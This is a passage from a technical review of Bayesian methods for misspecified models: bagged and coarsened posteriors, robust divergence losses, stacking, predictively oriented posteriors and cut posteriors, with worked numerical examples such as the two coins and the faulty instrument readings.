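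Under ordinary Bayes, the simplest DNA model's posterior overlapped with any other model's by at most 0.2%, and the protein model's overlapped with only one of the four DNA models'. After bagging, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Each species' sequence was also split in half, and the posteriors from the two halves were compared with each other and with the posterior from the full sequence. Ordinary posteriors from the same model often had little or no overlap, while bagged ones usually overlapped by 21% to 56%, though by less under the protein model.

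Posteriors can also overlap because they are spread over a huge number of trees. To check this, Huggins and Miller took the most flexible DNA model, whose ordinary 99% set contained only two trees. Bagged posteriors from all the DNA models still gave those two trees substantial probability. The experiment therefore shows that bagging improved agreement without making the posteriors extremely vague, but it can't show that bagging improved accuracy, because nobody knows the true whale tree.

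The same experiment exposed a weakness in the mismatch index that Huggins and Miller derive from bagging. When M = N, the index is 1 − 2v/v*, so it is near zero for a correct model and 0.6 in the variance-4 example. On the whale data, it was 0.84 for the most flexible DNA model but only 0.23 for the simplest, which Huggins and Miller think understates how wrong the simplest model is.

Each bagged posterior in the experiment required computing 100 ordinary posteriors. Running these computations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

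### Both methods on the two coins

In the earlier run of 515 heads and 485 tails, ordinary Bayes gives the 0.6 coin a posterior probability of almost 1, although the coin is fair. Coarsening with a = 100 reduces the odds in favor of the 0.6 coin from 1.5^30 to 1.5^(30/11), or about 3 to 1. In bagging with full-size resamples, the surplus of heads varies around 30 with a standard deviation of about 32, so a sizable minority of resamples favor the 0.4 coin.

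| Method | Probability of the 0.6 coin |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 99.9995% |
| Coarsened, a = 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Coarsened, a = 100 | 75% |
| Coarsened, a = 50 | 64% |
| Bagged, M = 1,000 | 83% |
| Bagged, M = 708 (N^0.95) | 78% |
| Bagged, M = 178 (N^0.75) | 65% |

Anyone who knows that both candidates are false must give zero probability to the coin landing heads 60% of the time, so none of these figures is that probability. The coarsened 75% applies to someone who assumes that one of the two coins produced a set of ideal tosses and that the recorded tosses only resemble them. The bagged 83% measures how consistently similar datasets would favor the 0.6 coin. It is close to the probability, calculated earlier from a flat prior, that 0.6 is the closer candidate, because both figures depend on the size of the surplus relative to its random variation. The coin's true frequency of heads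 can still be far from 0.6, even when it is reliably closer to 0.6 than to 0.4.

As the number of tosses grows, the coarsened probability approaches one half because the share of heads does too. The bagged probability with M = N does not converge, but it exceeds 99% for one coin or the other in only about 2% of large datasets. Under ordinary Bayes, the posterior probability exceeds 99% in 91% of runs of 10,000 tosses.

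Either method can still put nearly all the probability on a wrong model. If the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.7 and the coin is fair, coarsening with a = 100 still allows odds of about 800 to 1 in favor of 0.4. Bagging also gives 0.4 nearly all the probability, since almost every large resample favors it. Both methods reduce confidence in comparisons that chance could reverse, but neither shows that the favored model is wrong.

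### Variational bagging

Variational Bayes replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, which is much faster to compute. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) fits this approximation to each resample and averages the results. It uses the mean-field family, which leaves out correlations between parameters. Averaging restores the missing covariances because the centers fitted for different parameters move together from one resample to the next. The paper proves that when each resample is as large as the original dataset (M = N), credible sets are never overconfident about the least-wrong value in large samples, provided the approximation covers only the parameters and not other unobserved variables.

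Fan and colleagues say that the bagged variances are twice as large as they should be when the model is correct, and suggest halving them while keeping the covariances. Halving is exact only when the estimates are uncorrelated. In their example of two means with a correlation of 0.5, each mean-field variance is three quarters of the correct one, so the bagged variance is 1.75 times the correct one and halving it leaves it 12.5% too small.

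Fan and colleagues also trained neural networks on six simulated regression problems in which the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. Forecast intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes covered 92.9% to 93.8% without bagging and 94.6% to 95.7% with it. The gains are small, and they were measured on the original data, where a network may look better than it would on new cases. However, the method needed few resamples. They used ten for the networks, and about 30 were enough in the example with two means.

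### Objections and replies

Both methods waste information when the model is right. With a = 100, the coarsened posterior for a coin's probability of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.05 after a million tosses, a hundred times that of the ordinary posterior. Too much coarsening also favors models that are too simple. In a regression simulation in the 2015 version of the coarsening paper, all the coarsened intervals contained the true coefficients, but one was far wider than necessary. Miller and Dunson reply that if distortion is possible, some uncertainty remains however much data there is. This reply is sound only if a matches the amount of distortion. Bagging with M = N also widens intervals, but they still shrink as data accumulate.

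Setting the tolerance by hand is a more serious difficulty. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) object that finding the bend in the curve can take dozens of simulation runs, that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness, and that it failed in some simple cases in their experiments. In Miller and Dunson's simulations, wide ranges of a gave similar answers, and they recommend reporting results for several values. In the two-coin example, though, moving from a = 100 to a = 1,000 changes the conclusion from weak support to near certainty. Bagging depends less on a hand-set value, but the guidelines for its resample sizes when comparing models are also rough.

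Resampling single observations destroys any dependence between them. For the earlier series of readings with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbors, the posterior variance should be 19 times as large. Bagging with M = N only doubles it, so a 95% interval covers the mean about 48% of the time. Huggins and Miller suggest resampling whole blocks of a time series, but they have not worked out the theory. Coarsening has a version for time series, but its formula for w is again heuristic.

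Another objection is that coarsening breaks the usual rule for updating in stages. Multiplying the coarsened posterior from one batch of data by the coarsened likelihood of the next does not generally give the coarsened posterior for both. Miller and Dunson answer that the appropriate rule for partial information is Jeffrey's rule, which also motivates bagging.

The choice of distance also affects which kinds of distortion coarsening can handle. Coarsening with KL divergence tolerates small changes in a distribution's shape, but its approximation gives every observation the same reduced weight, so an outlier pulls the estimate about as far as it would without coarsening. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) instead uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In large samples, the analyst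 can then approximately find the parameter value with the highest coarsened likelihood by weighting observations individually, and can discount the ones that fit badly.

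## Changing the loss: robust divergences and posteriors aimed at prediction

A few bad readings can still pull the center of a tempered or coarsened posterior away from the rest of the data. A robust loss limits their influence. Another approach keeps log loss but applies it to the candidates' averaged forecast instead of to each candidate separately.

### Why log loss is fragile

The log loss of an observation goes to infinity as the probability the model assigns to it goes to zero. A candidate model that fits nearly all the data well can therefore have a higher total loss than a mediocre one because it assigns almost no probability to a few observations.

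Suppose an analyst has 1,000 readings from an instrument and estimates their center θ with a normal model of variance 1. Of these, 900 scatter around 0 with variance 1, but a fault puts the other 100 around 10. The ordinary posterior is centered on the overall mean, about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The value 0 is more than 30 standard deviations away, although 90% of the readings lie around it.

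Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the log loss by an average of 0.5 nats on each good reading, or 450 in total, but lowers it by 9.5 nats on each faulty one, or 950 in total. The net reduction of 500 nats favors θ = 1 over θ = 0 by odds of about 10²¹⁷ to 1. Correcting the posterior's width doesn't solve the problem, because the sandwich standard deviation is 0.1, which still leaves 0 ten standard deviations away.

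The traditional Bayesian way to handle outliers is to use a model with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution, which makes distant readings less surprising. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, object that a model should represent the analyst's best guess about the data, and that guarding against outliers is a separate task. They keep the model and change the loss in the generalized posterior.

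### The density-power loss

The most widely used replacement comes from the density power divergence, also called the beta-divergence, which Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues published in 1998. For a true density g, a model density f and a constant β above zero, it is

d(g, f) = ∫ [ f¹⁺ᵝ/(1 + β) − g fᵝ/β + g¹⁺ᵝ/(β(1 + β)) ] dz

At any point z, the derivative of the bracket with respect to f is fᵝ⁻¹(f − g). The bracket is therefore smallest when f = g, where its three terms sum to zero. So the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree.

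The last term does not depend on the model, so the analyst can drop it. The middle term is an average over the true distribution, which the analyst can replace with an average over the data. This leaves a loss for each observation:

ℓ(θ, y) = −p(y | θ)ᵝ/β + ∫ p(z | θ)¹⁺ᵝ dz / (1 + β)

As β goes to zero, this becomes log loss plus a constant. *Robust inference in inflated beta regression* (2026) describes the family as a smooth path from KL divergence to the L₂ distance, which is based on squared differences between densities. For β above zero, the first term approaches zero as y becomes impossible under the model. The integral penalizes models that concentrate their probability in a narrow range. In the instrument example, it is the same for every θ, so it has no effect.

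The derivative of the first term is the derivative of log loss multiplied by p(y | θ)ᵝ, so each observation counts in proportion to a power of the probability the model gives it. For the normal model, the weight relative to a reading exactly at θ is exp(−β(y − θ)²/2). With β = 0.5 and θ = 0, an outlier at 10 has a relative weight of e⁻²⁵, or about one 70-billionth, so the posterior settles close to 0.

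The density-power posterior downweights outliers less when they are close to the good data. If the faulty readings lay around 3 instead of 10, the ordinary posterior would settle at about 0.3 and the density-power posterior at about 0.08. The density-power posterior's error is smaller, but with enough data its interval would again be narrow enough to exclude 0.

A bounded loss also makes the prior matter more. If θ is very far from all the data, moving it farther away hardly changes the loss, so the posterior's tails have the same shape as the prior's. Jewson and colleagues warn that flat priors over an unlimited range no longer work and that a badly placed prior takes more data to overcome.

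The same change of loss can make comparisons between models less sensitive to outliers. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) shows that a single improbable observation can dominate a comparison of forecasts by log loss, but has a bounded effect on a comparison by beta-divergence.

### Other robust losses

Total variation, mentioned above as an alternative distance for coarsening, is closer than KL divergence to what a decision maker cares about. Jewson and colleagues note that if a forecast is within ε of the truth in total variation, acting on it loses at most 2ε in expected utility when utility runs from 0 to 1. KL divergence can be enormous even when total variation is tiny, so ordinary Bayes may reject a model that would lead to nearly optimal decisions. Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities, is small exactly when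 total variation is small, and is easier to work with.

However, both distances require an estimate of the true density, which is practical only with a few variables. Processing the data in two batches can also give a different posterior from processing them together, because the density estimate changes.

| Loss | What it needs | What it resists | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | The model's density and an estimate of the true one | Errors in the tails | Impractical with many variables |
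| Density power | The density and an integral of its power | Outliers where the model's density is low | The integral may have no formula |
| Gamma-divergence | The same density and integral | Heavy contamination far from the good data | Can't estimate the share of outliers |
| Hyvärinen (Fisher divergence) | Derivatives of the log density with respect to the data | Outliers, but only in weighted versions | Needs smooth densities |
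| Maximum mean discrepancy | Simulations from the model and a similarity function (kernel) | Outliers, if the kernel is bounded | Many simulations, and a kernel to choose |
| Kernel Stein discrepancy | Derivatives of the log density and a kernel | Outliers, with a suitably weighted kernel | Compares every pair of observations |

The last three losses work for models whose density cannot be calculated in full. The Hyvärinen and kernel Stein losses use only derivatives of the log density, so the constant that makes the density integrate to one drops out. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a simulator. It compares how similar the simulated points are to the real data with how similar the simulated points are to each other.

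In the instrument example, the plain Hyvärinen loss is (y − θ)² − 2. Its average is smallest when θ is the overall mean, so it gives the same wrong answer as log loss. MMD with a normal-shaped kernel of width 1 gives a loss proportional to −exp(−(y − θ)²/4), which has the same shape as the density-power loss with β = 0.5.

*Divergence-based Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Directional Data via von Mises-Fisher models* (2025) applies the density-power and gamma losses to directional data, where an outlier can point the opposite way from the other observations. The ordinary posterior mean was highly sensitive to such outliers, but the posterior means under these two losses were not.

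### Tests on contaminated data

Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, extend the density-power posterior so that it also estimates the share of outliers, ε. They give the model a total probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. For a given θ, the best value is

ε = 1 − (average of p(y | θ)ᵝ over the data) / (the average expected if the model were true)

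The method does not require a model of the outliers. In the instrument example, the readings around 10 add almost nothing to the first average, so the ratio is about 0.9 and ε is about 0.1.

They tested it on linear regressions with 1,000 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 1, adding 6 to a share of the outcomes. They simulated 30 datasets at each level of contamination. With 40% of the outcomes contaminated, the typical prediction error on clean data was 2.60 for ordinary Bayes and 2.32 for a Student's t model. Their method and the gamma-divergence kept it near 1, the lowest possible value. The estimated share of outliers averaged 39.9%. With no contamination it still averaged 3.5%, so a small estimated share isn't evidence of outliers.

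The results on real data were less consistent. Fujisawa and colleagues shifted 20% of the training outcomes in three regression datasets by about six standard deviations. On two datasets about robot arms, the robust posterior cut the average prediction error from 0.384 to 0.206 and from 0.045 to 0.027. On California house prices, the error fell from 1.57 to 0.97, but the result varied greatly between five random splits, and average log loss was slightly worse than under ordinary Bayes. One split contained a house with extreme features that the robust fit predicted very badly. The method also flagged 24% of the house prices as outliers, more than the 20% that had been shifted, perhaps because a linear model did not fit some of the unshifted prices.

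### The scale of the loss and the tuning constant

Unlike other losses, log loss has a natural scale, because multiplying it by a constant breaks its link to probability. Jewson and colleagues set the learning rate w to 1, arguing that when a divergence is written in its standard form, its size is not arbitrary. But that size can depend on the units of the data. Converting lengths from meters to centimeters divides every density by 100. Log loss changes only by a constant, which cancels, but the density-power loss with β = 0.5 shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the same data count for a tenth as much.

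Fujisawa and colleagues make the result independent of units by scaling the loss as if the analyst had first standardized the data, but this doesn't guarantee correct coverage. In the instrument example with β = 0.5 and w = 1, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.057, while the estimate varies by about 0.036 between datasets. Matching them requires a w of about 2.4, but the standardizing rule gives about 1.8. The calibration methods for tempered posteriors also work here. Jewson observes that the literature mostly treats log loss with a wrong model and a general loss as the same problem.

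The constant β sets how much precision the analyst gives up for protection. For the mean of a normal model with the correct variance, the trade-off looks like this:

| β | Relative weight of a reading 3 standard deviations away | Extra variance if there are no outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 19% |
| 1 | 1% | 54% |

In the instrument example, even β = 0.1 moves the center to about 0.01, because a reading at 10 has less than 1% of the weight of one at 0. Outliers closer to the good data require a larger β. One practical approach is to decide how much extra variance is acceptable on clean data and use the β that gives that amount. Jewson cites his work with David Rossell on choosing the constants of similar robust losses from the data. Fujisawa and colleagues, however, used values of 0.5 and 1 in their main tests and list a data-driven choice for their method as an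 open problem.

### Each loss has its own best model

In the instrument example, the least-wrong center is 1 under log loss and 0 under the density-power loss. More data can't settle which is better, because that depends on how the analyst will use the estimate. If the readings around 10 come from a fault, the analyst wants 0. If the numbers are insurance claims instead, the average claim is 1, and an insurer that set its prices around 0 would ignore the claims that account for nearly all its costs.

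Jewson and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of divergence as a judgment the analyst makes, like the choice of prior and model. They recommend log loss for someone who sets betting odds, because calling an event impossible can be ruinous. For a treatment policy meant to serve most patients, they would give less weight to extreme cases. The analyst has to specify only how much the tails matter, not an exact utility function.

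A forecast made with a robust loss can still miss part of the data. The normal distribution around 0 gives almost no probability to readings near 10, although one reading in ten falls there. Some model errors also don't involve outliers. McLatchie and colleagues simulated a regression in which the slope was 2 for a random half of the observations and −2 for the others. A generalized posterior that concentrates on a single slope misrepresents such data whichever loss it uses, while averaging the predictive distributions for the two slopes could describe them exactly.

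### Stacking

Stacking looks for the best average directly. Yao and colleagues, whose stacking paper came up earlier in connection with M-open problems, apply it to Bayesian models by choosing the weights w₁, ..., w_K that maximize

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The last factor is model Mₖ's forecast for observation i after fitting to all the other observations, so a flexible model can't score better merely because it was fitted to the observation it forecasts. To avoid refitting every model n times, Yao and colleagues reweight draws from each model's posterior given all the data.

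The two coins have no parameters to fit, so stacking only requires choosing q, the weight on the 0.6 coin. The averaged forecast for heads is then 0.4 + 0.2q. For the run of 515 heads and 485 tails, the best forecast is 0.515, so q is 0.575. Ordinary Bayes puts 99.9995% of the weight on the 0.6 coin. The stacked forecast's total log loss is about 15 nats lower than that coin's.

With a fair coin, the stacking weight q varies around one half with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in runs of 1,000 tosses. It converges to one half as the run gets longer, while the ordinary posterior keeps swinging between the two coins. The value 0.575 is the proportion in which the two forecasts predict best when mixed, not the probability that the coin is the 0.6 one.

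Stacking averages a short list of models, but the parameters within each model still follow an ordinary posterior. Stacking therefore doesn't stop the posterior of a continuous parameter from concentrating.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues extend the idea to all the parameter values of a model. Their predictively oriented (PrO) posterior is the distribution Q that minimizes

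−(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σ Q(θ) p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n

The ordinary posterior's objective, given earlier, has the logarithm inside the average over θ. Moving the logarithm outside scores only the averaged forecast, so a candidate can gain weight by covering observations that the others miss. On the run of 515 heads, the prior term lowers the weight of the 0.6 coin only from 0.575 to 0.573. The definition also allows other proper scoring rules and learning rates.

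The PrO posterior concentrates if no mixture of candidates predicts better than the best single candidate, even when the model is wrong. If one candidate is true, the posterior concentrates on it, perhaps more slowly than an ordinary posterior. If some mixture predicts better, the posterior stays spread out however much data the analyst collects. In some cases a mixture equals the true distribution, which McLatchie and colleagues call convex recovery. This happens with a fair coin in the two-coin class and with the instrument readings, which match a mixture with 90% of the weight on θ = 0 and 10% on θ = 10.

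When mixing helps, the PrO posterior's expected forecasts are provably strictly better than those of a generalized posterior with the same score, once the sample is large enough. When a candidate is true, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The proofs use a learning rate that grows roughly like √n, so the prior's influence fades more slowly than under Bayes' rule. The proofs that Q itself converges to the best mixture and that its forecast intervals have correct coverage in large samples assume convex recovery. The simulations suggest that Q converges more generally.

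The spread of a PrO posterior reflects how much θ must vary to give good forecasts, rather than uncertainty about the least-wrong value. For example, when the normal model assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, averaging its forecasts over a normal distribution for θ with variance 3 gives the correct variance, so the PrO posterior approaches that distribution. Forecasts for the next measurement become correct, which tempering could not achieve. But someone who read the same posterior as uncertainty about the mean would conclude that the mean was known only to within a few units, even after a million measurements had determined it almost exactly.

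### Computing a PrO posterior

The formula for the PrO posterior shows why an analyst can't update it one observation at a time. With log loss and the objective above, it satisfies

Q(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp( Σᵢ p(yᵢ | θ)/p_Q(yᵢ) )

where p_Q(yᵢ) is the averaged forecast for observation i. Q appears on both sides. A new observation changes Q, which changes the averaged forecast and therefore the contribution of every earlier observation. The analyst has to keep all the data and solve the problem again.

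McLatchie and colleagues solve it with a set of parameter values, called particles, that move together. At each step, every particle moves in the direction that improves its log likelihood, with observation i weighted by p(yᵢ | θ)/p_Q(yᵢ). It also moves toward regions that the prior favors and receives a small random displacement. After many steps, the particles' positions approximate Q.

The weights keep the particles apart. In the instrument example, suppose 90% of the particles are near 0 and 10% are near 10. For a particle at 10, each of the 100 faulty readings has a weight of about 10, because only a tenth of the particles explain it, and the good readings have almost no weight. For a particle at 0, each of the 900 good readings has a weight of about 1.1. The weights add up to about 1,000 in both cases, so neither group gains at the other's expense.

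McLatchie and colleagues say that simple implementations of this method, mean-field Langevin dynamics, are infeasible with many parameters and need careful tuning. A related approach, predictive variational inference, restricts Q to a convenient family of distributions, such as the mixtures of normal distributions used in *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models* (2026). This saves computation but can leave an error that more data won't remove.

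### Experiments with PrO posteriors

In a classification test, McLatchie and colleagues scattered 1,000 points over a square divided into quarters. The label was always 0 in the top left quarter, always 1 in the bottom right, and decided by a coin toss in the other two. The ordinary posterior for a logistic model concentrated on one dividing line, which made its predictions in the coin-toss quarters far too confident. The PrO posterior spread across several lines. A vertical line and a horizontal one, for example, agree in the two predictable quarters and disagree in the other two, so their average forecast there gives each label a probability of one half.

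They also used a regression with 21 parameters to estimate redshift, a measure of distance, from the colors of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. Most of the redshifts were small, but the model did not fit a long tail of large ones. Ordinary forecast intervals were overconfident at levels above 90%. PrO's intervals had much better coverage, and its log loss on held-out data was lower.

Interpreting the parameters is riskier. On 5,988 putts by professional golfers, the PrO posterior for the effect of distance on success had two peaks, which McLatchie and colleagues suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. But a putt either goes in or misses, so if we don't know who played it, we can estimate only the success rate at each distance. Two groups with different logistic curves could produce the same rates as one group with a curve of another shape.

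The choice of loss still matters for PrO posteriors. With log loss, a PrO posterior is optimized to forecast outliers along with the rest of the data. McLatchie and colleagues expect that one based on a robust score such as MMD would instead recover the mixture that describes the uncontaminated data.

*Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) defines a family of posteriors between the ordinary and PrO posteriors. It replaces the log loss of the average with −(1/α) log Σ Q(θ) p(y | θ)ᵅ, where α = 1 gives the PrO objective and α near zero gives the ordinary one. On the 515 heads and without the prior term, the best weight on the 0.6 coin is 0.575 at α = 1 and 0.65 at α = 0.5, and it reaches 1 once α falls below about 0.15. The paper applies this family to fine-tuning language models on conflicting examples. Several small sets of adjustable parameters share one fixed model,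 and each example mostly trains the sets that already predict it well.

### Comparing the two posteriors to detect misspecification

Since the ordinary and PrO posteriors agree in large samples when the model is true, a lasting disagreement is evidence against the model. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turn this into a test:

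1. Compute both posteriors and the forecasts they imply.
2. Measure the squared MMD between the two forecasts, averaged over the observed inputs.
3. Simulate many datasets from the model at the ordinary posterior's mean, and repeat the first two steps on each.
4. Reject the model if the real difference is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

With 515 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary forecast for heads is 0.60 and the PrO forecast is 0.515. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.6, the two forecasts would almost never differ this much.

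Almost the same program can compute both posteriors. Liu and colleagues use a particle method without random noise, and switching from the ordinary posterior to the PrO one takes one changed line, which adds the weights p(yᵢ | θ)/p_Q(yᵢ). In simulated regressions, the difference between the two posteriors was far outside the simulated range when the assumed curve was wrong. Wrong models were easier to detect with more data and harder to detect with more parameters. Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten had little effect. Their proof that the test has the right rate of false alarms in large samples covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and it requires further conditions that they have not shown to hold in general.

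Their main application was seismic tomography, which estimates the speed of waves underground from their travel times. They simulated 256 readings from 16 sensors and estimated the speed in 441 cells. The full test would have taken too long, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. This comparison takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary analysis. With the correct sensor positions, the maps were almost identical. When the model assumed wrong positions, the maps clearly differed, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. But in the central region the ordinary posterior was less certain than the other one, so a wrong model does not make it too narrow everywhere.

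The comparison can detect only errors that mixing would reduce. If a normal model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 1/4, every mixture of its forecasts has a variance of at least 1. Both posteriors then concentrate on the same mean, and the test does not detect the error even though the ordinary intervals are twice as wide as they should be. The method also assumes that observations are independent given their inputs. Liu and colleagues note that an ordinary posterior predictive check does not require this assumption.

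## Cut posteriors: keeping a faulty part of the model from distorting the rest

Large models often combine several submodels, called modules, each with its own data, and analysts may trust some modules more than others. In drug development, for example, a pharmacokinetic module describes how a drug's concentration in the body changes over time, and a pharmacodynamic module describes the drug's effects. Researchers usually understand the pharmacokinetic module better. A joint Bayesian analysis fits both at once, so a fault in the pharmacodynamic module can change the pharmacokinetic estimates, even when good data already support them. A cut posterior prevents this by estimating the trusted module from its own data alone.

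### How a joint posterior spreads an error

Suppose the first dataset, y₁, depends only on a parameter θ, while the second, y₂, depends on θ and a further parameter φ. The ordinary, or full, posterior for θ is

p(θ | y₁, y₂) ∝ p(θ | y₁) p(y₂ | θ)

where p(y₂ | θ) is the likelihood of the second dataset averaged over the prior for φ. Statisticians call this factor feedback. The cut posterior leaves it out:

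p_cut(θ, φ) = p(θ | y₁) p(φ | θ, y₂)

Uncertainty about θ still carries over into φ, which it would not if the analyst plugged in a single estimate of θ.

Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009) studied how suspect information can dominate a joint analysis in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) gave a numerical example of this problem in *Better together?*. An analyst has 100 sound measurements of θ and 1,000 others that are too high by 1, all with variance 1. The model allows for a bias φ in the second set, but its prior for φ is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the true value of θ is 0, the two sets average exactly 0 and 1, and the prior for θ is flat.

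The average of the sound measurements has a variance of 1/100. As an estimate of θ, the model gives the other average a variance of 1/1,000 + 0.1², or 0.011. The full posterior weights each average by the inverse of its variance, about 100 and 91:

center = (100 × 0 + 91 × 1) / (100 + 91) = 0.48

The full posterior's standard deviation is 1/√191, or 0.07, so the true value is more than six standard deviations from its center. With a million biased measurements instead of 1,000, the center would move to 0.50. The cut posterior stays centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 biased measurements, the estimated bias φ is 0.91 under the cut posterior, because the prior pulls φ toward zero, and 0.48 under the full posterior.

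### Why the obvious sampler fails

Bayesian software usually explores a posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The cut function in WinBUGS and OpenBUGS modifies this walk so that it alternates between updating θ from the first dataset alone and updating φ given the new θ.

This would work if the program could draw φ afresh from p(φ | θ, y₂) every time. Often it can only move φ part of the way from its old value, which suited the previous θ, so φ lags behind. In ordinary MCMC, the update of θ compensates for this lag by taking the current φ into account, but under the cut it ignores φ, so the lag goes uncorrected.

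In *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, Plummer (2015) ran the cut function on one model with three updating methods and got three different answers. Two separate runs of each method agreed with each other, so a standard convergence check would not have detected the problem.

Ordinary MCMC can't easily target the cut posterior, because that requires calculating p(y₂ | θ), which rarely has a formula. The usual alternative is multiple imputation, also called nested MCMC, which draws many values of θ from p(θ | y₁), runs a separate chain for φ at each one, and pools the results. This is slow, although the chains can run in parallel. Plummer also proposed moving θ to its new value in small steps and updating φ at each step, so that φ stays close to its conditional distribution given θ. In his example the results stabilized at between 64 and 128 steps, but the method is only approximate. *Stochastic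 Approximation Cut Algorithm for Inference in Modularized Bayesian Models* (2020) develops another sampler for the same problem.

### Papillomavirus and cervical cancer

Plummer's example is based on a study of human papillomavirus (HPV) and cervical cancer in 13 countries. The first module uses surveys to estimate the share of women aged 55 to 64 with a high-risk HPV infection. The second uses cancer registries and assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate rises linearly with that share. HPV is known to cause cervical cancer, but the linear relationship is speculative.

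The two posteriors for the slope of this line barely overlap. In Plummer's plots, the cut posterior lies roughly between 5 and 20, and the full posterior mostly at higher values. With a slope of 10, ten percentage points more infection multiplies the cancer rate by 2.7, and with a slope of 20, by 7.4.

The feedback also changes the infection estimates. Jacob and colleagues found that the full posterior matched the survey-only estimates for some countries but not others. When a country's cancer rate does not fit the line, the joint analysis can shift that country's estimated infection rate until the two rates fit the line.

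*Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (2021) tests whether the gap between the two posteriors is larger than chance would produce. On the HPV data, the gap was larger than in every simulated dataset used for comparison. On data simulated from the fitted model, the same test found an unremarkable gap. These results are good evidence that the modules conflict, but the test can't show which one is at fault.

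### Estimating the effect of a treatment

In an observational study, people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't. Researchers often correct for this by comparing treated and untreated people with similar propensity scores. A person's propensity score is their estimated probability of receiving the treatment given their characteristics. In a joint Bayesian analysis, the outcomes influence these scores, which is odd because researchers in a randomized trial assign treatments before seeing any outcomes.

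Jacob and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with six characteristics and a treatment that had no effect. The model for who received the treatment was correct, but the model for the outcome was not. The cut posterior for the treatment effect was centered near zero, while the full posterior was shifted toward a negative effect. Plugging in a single estimate of the propensity scores also gave an effect near zero, so keeping the outcome model from influencing the scores was enough to remove the shift.

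### Deciding when to cut

Jacob and colleagues propose choosing distributions by predictive accuracy. The analyst first finds the distribution for θ that best predicts the first dataset, measured by log loss. The analyst then keeps this distribution for θ fixed and picks the joint distribution that best predicts the second dataset.

In the measurement example, predictions based on the sound data alone scored about 20 nats better on those data than predictions that also used the biased data. Even predictions from the prior alone would have beaten the full model's by about 14 nats. The procedure therefore selects the cut posterior, as it does in the HPV and propensity-score examples.

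In all three examples, however, the full posterior predicted the second dataset better than the cut posterior. For the HPV data the difference was about 109 nats, presumably because the joint analysis can adjust the infection rates to match the cancer counts. The procedure favors cutting because it starts from the first dataset, on the assumption that θ should mean what it means in the first module, but someone who only wanted to forecast cancer cases would have no reason to start from that dataset.

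### Partial cuts

A suspect module may still contain useful information. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes cutting as a trade-off between bias and variance, since a little feedback can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias. Carmona and Nicholls introduced a way to allow some of it in *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020). Their influence parameter, γ, runs from 0 for a full cut to 1 for the ordinary posterior. *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference* (2022) sets out the construction in two steps:

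1. Compute a posterior for θ and a temporary copy of φ, with the likelihood of the second dataset raised to the power γ.
2. Discard the copy and draw φ from p(φ | θ, y₂), with the second dataset at full weight.

The copy is needed because the second dataset should have less influence on θ but not on φ. For the measurement example, the posterior for θ changes with γ as follows:

| γ | Center | Standard deviation |
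|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.074 |
| 1 (full) | 0.48 | 0.072 |

Setting γ to 0.5 hardly reduces the error. With so many biased measurements, the assumed spread of the bias is the main limit on their weight, and γ doesn't change that spread. The analyst has to set γ far lower to remove most of the error.

One way to choose γ is to minimize a loss that reflects the purpose of the analysis. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Spatial Frequency Fields and Sample Locations* (2024) does this for dialect maps, where γ controls how much texts of unknown origin influence the map.

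### What happens in large samples

*Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) proves a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for cut posteriors, showing that they approach a normal distribution centered on the two-step estimate. That estimate takes the θ that best fits the first dataset, then the φ that best fits the second given that θ. If the first module is correct, credible sets for θ have the right coverage even if the second is wrong. Credible sets for φ can have the wrong coverage if the second module is wrong or the two datasets are correlated.

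Their simulations used two measurements per person. The first had a true mean of θ = 0. The second had a true mean of 1 + x, where x was known, but the model assumed it was θ + φx. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the least-wrong values across 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people each. In the second row, the two measurements had correlated noise, and the second measurement was noisier than the model assumed.

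| Noise | Method | θ | φ | θ + φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | Cut posterior | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Correlated | Cut posterior | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| As assumed | Bootstrap | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Correlated | Bootstrap | 95% | 94% | 94% |

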